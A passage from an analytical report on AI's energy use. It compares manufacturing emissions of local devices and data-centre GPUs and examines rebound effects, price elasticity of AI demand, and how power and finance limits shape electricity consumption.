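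*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives manufacturing emissions of 164 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for an H100 and 1,400 kilograms for the host computer that holds four of them. With a quarter of the host's emissions added, each GPU accounts for 514 kilograms, though the H100 figure leaves out some emissions. Apple's *Mac Studio Product Environmental Report* (2025) gives 276 kilograms over the life of an M4 Max model, of which production accounts for 52%, or about 144 kilograms.

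A Mac therefore has lower manufacturing emissions than a GPU with its share of a server, but it also does less work. Per kilowatt of maximum power, manufacturing emissions are about 990 kilograms for the Mac and 400 for the H100 server. At a ratio of 0.5, the Macs would need half as much power for the same work, which would nearly close the gap if they were equally busy. The accounting methods differ too. Apple's *Mac mini Product Environmental Report* (2026) gives only 30 kilograms for the Mac mini, but it counts the electricity for manufacturing and customer use as zero.

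How often people use the machines makes the largest difference. In the first case, desktops would use 51 TWh a year for work that would take 102 TWh in data centres. About 40 million M4 Max machines could do it if each ran at its maximum 145 watts all year, but it would take about 400 million if each worked only 10% of the time.

Apple's 144 kilograms corresponds to about 310 kilowatt-hours at 0.46 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the world average that Guégain and Coignion use. This is only a rough measure of manufacturing energy, since some emissions come from materials and chemicals. Spread over the four years of use that Apple assumes, manufacturing would add 3 TWh a year for 40 million machines and 31 TWh a year for 400 million. The 400 million machines would also use 19 TWh a year while idle, at 6 watts each. Manufacturing and idle power together would cancel almost all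 of the 51 TWh saving.

That calculation assumes people buy the computers specifically for AI. If they already own the computers for other work, AI does not add the full manufacturing or idle energy. The energy used to manufacture data-centre servers would also fall slightly, by roughly 3.5 TWh a year, assuming H100 servers with 1,500 watts of site capacity per GPU, a five-year life and the same carbon conversion.

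AI work wears out phone batteries, which shortens the phones' lives. Guégain and Coignion assume that a phone lasts for 1,000 full charges. An iPhone 14 battery then delivers about 12.7 kilowatt-hours over its life, so the phone's 48 kilograms of manufacturing emissions come to 3.8 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Electricity, including charger losses, adds less than 0.6 kilograms. Local inference on the two phones therefore had 5 to 7 times the emissions of batched server inference, and manufacturing accounted for 84% to 87% of the phones' emissions. This result assumes that people replace the whole phone when its battery wears out. Increasing battery life from 500 to 2,000 charges cut the gap to about a quarter, but did not eliminate it.

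Large unified memories also add to manufacturing emissions, even when they save electricity in use. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate a card's footprint from its processor area, memory size and other parts. Their values imply 1.84 kilograms per gigabyte of memory, or 470 kilograms for 256 GB. Apple reports only 382 kilograms for the whole life of an M3 Ultra model, but doesn't state its memory size. The model may overestimate current emissions because its memory data come from chips made between 2015 and 2021.

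*Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) puts the emissions from constructing a 1 MW data centre at 1,829 tonnes. At that rate, moving a quarter of inference to users' devices would avoid about 43 million tonnes, because 23.3 GW of data centres would not need to be built. Producing 40 million Macs would emit about 6 million tonnes, and producing 400 million would emit about 58 million. A gigawatt campus may need less material per megawatt than a 1 MW centre, which would reduce the saving. The saving would also be smaller if construction had already begun.

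Estimates of the water used in manufacturing are much less certain. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* uses 0.003 litres per GPU-hour, or about 105 litres over four years. With the study's overhead multiplier and 1.11 litres per kilowatt-hour of generation, a GPU drawing 400 watts would consume 0.93 litres an hour through its electricity, and manufacturing would add 0.3% to that. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reports that the French AI company Mistral attributes 5% of its water footprint to hardware manufacturing. Morand and colleagues found no good recent open data on water use in making computing equipment, so the water needed to make millions of additional desktops is largely unknown.

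## Whether efficiency lowers total consumption

If better hardware makes AI work cheaper, people may want more of it, and the extra work uses some of the electricity saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the 1860s, Jevons observed that Britain's coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because cheap steam power spread to new uses. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency mining, distinguishes a partial rebound, in which consumption falls by less than expected, from backfire, in which consumption rises. The term "Jevons paradox" refers to backfire.

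### The elasticity formula

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% lower price brings about 1% more use. Suppose that the cost of AI work falls in proportion to its energy. Hardware with an energy ratio of r then cuts the price to r times its old level, use grows by a factor of r^(−ε), and each unit of work needs r times the energy:

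total energy = r × r^(−ε) = r^(1 − ε)

At a ratio of 0.5, total energy is 0.71 times the original for ε = 0.5, unchanged for ε = 1, and 1.41 times the original for ε = 1.5. In the first case calculated earlier, a quarter of inference, using 102 TWh a year, moved to machines with a ratio of 0.5. The 51 TWh saving shrinks to 30 TWh at ε = 0.5 and vanishes at ε = 1. At ε = 1.5, consumption rises by 42 TWh.

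A data centre's cost depends only loosely on its energy use, however, because electricity is a small part of the total. In Epoch AI's model, an American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. The model's inputs are a PUE of 1.14, 71% utilisation and an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. These imply that the data centre uses 7.1 TWh of electricity a year, at a cost of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest pays for equipment. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would be about $13 billion.

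If a new chip halved the electricity bill but cost as much to buy for the same amount of work, the total cost would therefore fall by only about 3.5%. The true figure is somewhat higher because the site would also need less cooling and power equipment. The table compares the two assumptions, with energy use before the change set at 1.

| Elasticity | Energy if the whole cost halves | Energy if only the electricity bill halves |
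|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.53 |

Rebound is almost negligible in the last column. New generations of chips are closer to the middle column, because they also do more work per dollar. At EPRI's rates of improvement, 40% a year for computing per watt and 30% for computing per dollar, backfire occurs only if the elasticity is above about 1.3.

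### Estimates for AI

The most careful estimates are in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy tokens from many models and providers. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare price and use while holding the model fixed. They found price elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on the controls. The standard error on the second is 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 fit the data.

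These figures overstate how much total demand responds to price. A switch to a cheaper host of the same model counts as a response, even if the customer uses no more AI than before. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run, but they do not rule it out over several years, since companies take time to decide what to use AI for.

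Other estimates scatter widely:

- *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. It compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides much of the effect of price.
- For cloud computing in general, Hull and Sattath cite 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, and about 0.5 to 0.94 in more recent studies.
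- *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives 1.42, but this comes from a simulated price cut and depends on the model's assumptions.

Growth figures alone can't establish a much higher elasticity, because they don't separate the effect of price from other causes. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But models also improved, and agents began to use more tokens per request. Nobody knows how much use would have grown at constant prices, but if it would have grown fourfold, the elasticity was less than 0.5.

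Counting tokens can also understate the rebound. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price paid per token hardly changed because customers moved to better models. If those models use more energy per token, energy consumption grows faster than the number of tokens.

In the energy model that Kim and colleagues extended, changing the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed American AI electricity use by no more than 5%. This is weak evidence against rebound, because the test held energy per operation fixed, so the price of computing would have changed little. Varying their assumption about how demand grows with income had a much larger effect, changing mid-century consumption by −56% to +146%. Much of the growth in AI use may therefore happen whether or not hardware improves. In that case, consumption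 would still rise, but efficiency gains would keep it lower than it would otherwise have been.

For the next few years, an elasticity of demand between 0.5 and 1 seems most plausible for the whole market. In that range, efficiency gains would still save some energy, even if the cost per unit of computing fell as fast as the energy per unit. The long-run elasticity could well be above 1.

### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

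The 2010s are the best precedent for efficiency holding consumption down. The main study is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, which Masanet, Shehabi and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2020. Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). World data-centre electricity use rose 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, while the number of computing jobs running at once grew 6.5-fold, storage capacity 26-fold and network traffic 11-fold.

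Several gains made this possible. Virtualisation let one physical server do the work of several, so the number of servers needed per job fell by a factor of five and the total rose by only 30%. Servers' energy use per computation fell by a factor of four, and storage drives' energy use per terabyte fell by almost a factor of ten. Average PUE fell by 25% as work moved from companies' own server rooms to large cloud sites.

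At 2010 efficiency, the computing done in 2018 would have used about 1,260 TWh. The difference between that figure and actual use overstates the saving, because cheap computing was one reason people used so much of it. The formula also gives a flat total for an elasticity of 1. The plateau is good evidence that efficiency can keep pace with demand for eight years, but it doesn't show how much of that demand efficiency created.

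Koomey and colleagues thought that the remaining potential for efficiency gains could hold consumption roughly constant through one more doubling of computing. In a later comparison, *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that workloads grew from 180 to 800 million while electricity use rose from 200 TWh to between 240 and 340 TWh. Energy per workload still fell by 62% to 73%, but this was no longer enough to keep total consumption constant. IEA estimates of consumption, which Our World in Data reproduces, rise from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025.

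Some past efficiency gains cannot be repeated. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the saving from moving work into efficient cloud data centres has already been made, since the major AI companies start there. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of 1.145 for American AI sites, so even eliminating all overhead would save less than 13% of the energy they use.

Chips can still become more efficient, but partly through different methods. William Dally of NVIDIA told the National Academies workshop that AI hardware had become 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024. Much of this gain came from representing numbers with 4 bits instead of 32. Dally considered that method "largely mined out" and expected little from smaller transistors. He said the next gains would have to come from sparsity (skipping calculations that barely affect the answer), better software, and smaller,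 specialised models.

Raising GPU utilisation is the closest equivalent to the earlier gains from virtualisation. S&P Global (2026) puts GPU utilisation at 30% to 40%, compared with a target of 70% to 80% for ordinary servers that run virtualisation software. Going from 35% to 75% would cut energy per unit of work by 28%, based on the Berkeley researchers' power figures for an H100 server. Operators can make this gain only once, and only if they can spread out the peaks in demand that leave servers idle at other times.

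### Lighter tasks and heavier uses

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centre electricity consumption. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025.

Part of the explanation is that people can now ask AI to do tasks that need more energy. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning through a problem or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. A small shift towards such tasks can cancel a large efficiency gain. Suppose that every task becomes ten times as efficient, but 0.9% of requests switch from simple text to tasks that need 1,000 times as much energy. Average energy per request then returns to its old level. If the heavier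 tasks need only 100 times as much energy, the same happens when 9% of requests switch.

The measurements covered earlier make a factor of 1,000 plausible. By a rough comparison, one coding-agent request in AgentX uses about 20 times the energy of the median Gemini prompt, so an agent that made 50 such requests to finish a job would use about 1,000 times as much.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that demand for reasoning AI has no natural ceiling. Demand for earlier kinds of computing levelled off because people can watch only so much video and read only so many search results. A reasoning model, however, can keep improving its answer by computing for longer, and software agents can send requests without waiting for a person. Even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, Wiesner and colleagues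 expect companies to put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use.

The evidence on what customers buy is less one-sided. Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens come from models well below the best available, and that people choose cheap, fairly weak models for translation and trivia. More computing apparently isn't worth the price for such work. But when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, total use seemed to grow rather than just shift from other models, whereas new versions of Anthropic's more expensive Claude Sonnet mostly displaced older ones. Demand seems nearly saturated for some tasks but far from saturated for others, especially programming.

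*Expert Assessment* cites a 2022 paper in which Meta reported a rebound effect: its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. S&P Global also invokes the Jevons paradox, but its estimate implies only a partial rebound. It thinks efficiency could avoid "tens of percent" of the capacity that would otherwise be added, without fully offsetting growth.

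### When power is the limit

If an operator has more customers than its grid connection can serve, more efficient hardware lets it sell more tokens from the same megawatts, and the site's consumption stays the same. If the 100 MW site described earlier installed machines with an energy ratio of 0.5, it could produce twice as many tokens and still use 438 GWh a year.

NVIDIA makes this argument to sell its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Computex trade fair in 2026 that a data centre with one gigawatt of power "will not have more", so throughput per watt determines its revenue (CEOInterviews, *Jensen Huang on energy efficiency*). He had made the same case to investors in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The argument also applies to cooling. NVIDIA gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, so a site with a 1 GW connection could run 909 MW of computing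 equipment instead of 800 MW while drawing the same power from the grid.

Efficiency can even raise such a site's consumption. NVIDIA's power-management software fits up to 30% more GPUs into a 500 MW site and keeps the total draw closer to the site's limit. If the average draw of the 100 MW site also rose by 30%, its load factor would rise from 50% to 65% and its annual use from 438 to 569 GWh.

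Any saving has to come later, from sites that companies decide not to build, and it too depends on elasticity (ε). Huang's claim holds for one operator that sells at the market price, but if every operator doubles its output, the price has to fall until customers buy it all. With total power fixed, revenue per site changes by a factor of r^(1/ε − 1). At a ratio of r = 0.5, revenue halves if ε = 0.5, stays the same if ε = 1, and rises 26% if ε = 1.5. Companies should build fewer sites in the first case, because new ones become much less attractive, but they have a reason to build more in the last.

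Cloud companies report that supply is currently the limit. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Sundar Pichai of Alphabet calling the company "supply constrained" in the second quarter of 2026, and Andy Jassy of Amazon expecting too little capacity in 2026 and 2027. Both have an interest in reassuring investors, but prices support their claims. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

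If shortages of chips and grid connections last until about 2030, as the IEA expects, more efficient hardware introduced in 2028 would mostly increase the amount of AI work done by 2030 and do little to reduce that year's total electricity use. A reduction would be more likely in the 2030s, when companies could respond by building fewer sites.

### If demand or money runs out first

Supply may not stay the limit for that long. Ara Khazarian, chief economist of the corporate spending platform Ramp, sees a "crack in the AI thesis". The average price American businesses on the platform paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. The share of their use going to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% within about a month. The top 1% of spenders cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, according to Fortune (2026). If customers spend less as prices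 fall, demand is inelastic and efficient hardware should save electricity.

But this is one month of spending on one platform, and other figures from 2026 suggest the opposite. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

Epoch AI is more concerned about finance. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Once the leading AI companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's computing, spending would have to more than double each year for them to keep quadrupling their own computing annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, and sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026. The IEA likewise warns that construction now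 depends on capital markets, and therefore on the returns investors expect.

The telecoms crash of the early 2000s shows that investments can fail while use keeps growing. *Jevons or DWDM?*, divergentcompute's commentary on AI investment, argues that internet traffic rose throughout the crash, but network capacity per dollar grew faster than revenue. Companies need revenue to repay debt, however much traffic they carry. AI revenue has to grow as prices fall, which again requires an elasticity above 1 unless demand grows for other reasons.

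If demand levelled off, better hardware would save nearly as much electricity as the fixed-work calculations suggest, although idle servers would still draw power. If budgets were the limit instead, better hardware would save little electricity, because a dollar would still buy almost as many watts of hardware, as in EPRI's spending-based estimate.

Wiesner and colleagues propose that governments limit rebound with caps on energy use or with taxes. A tax would have to be large, because doubling the price of electricity would add only 7% to the cost of Epoch AI's model data centre. At an elasticity of 1, that would reduce use by about 6.5%, plus whatever operators saved by choosing more efficient machines. A cap would fix the total directly. More efficient hardware would then produce more computing from the same electricity across a whole country, as it does at a site already using all the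 power its grid connection can supply.
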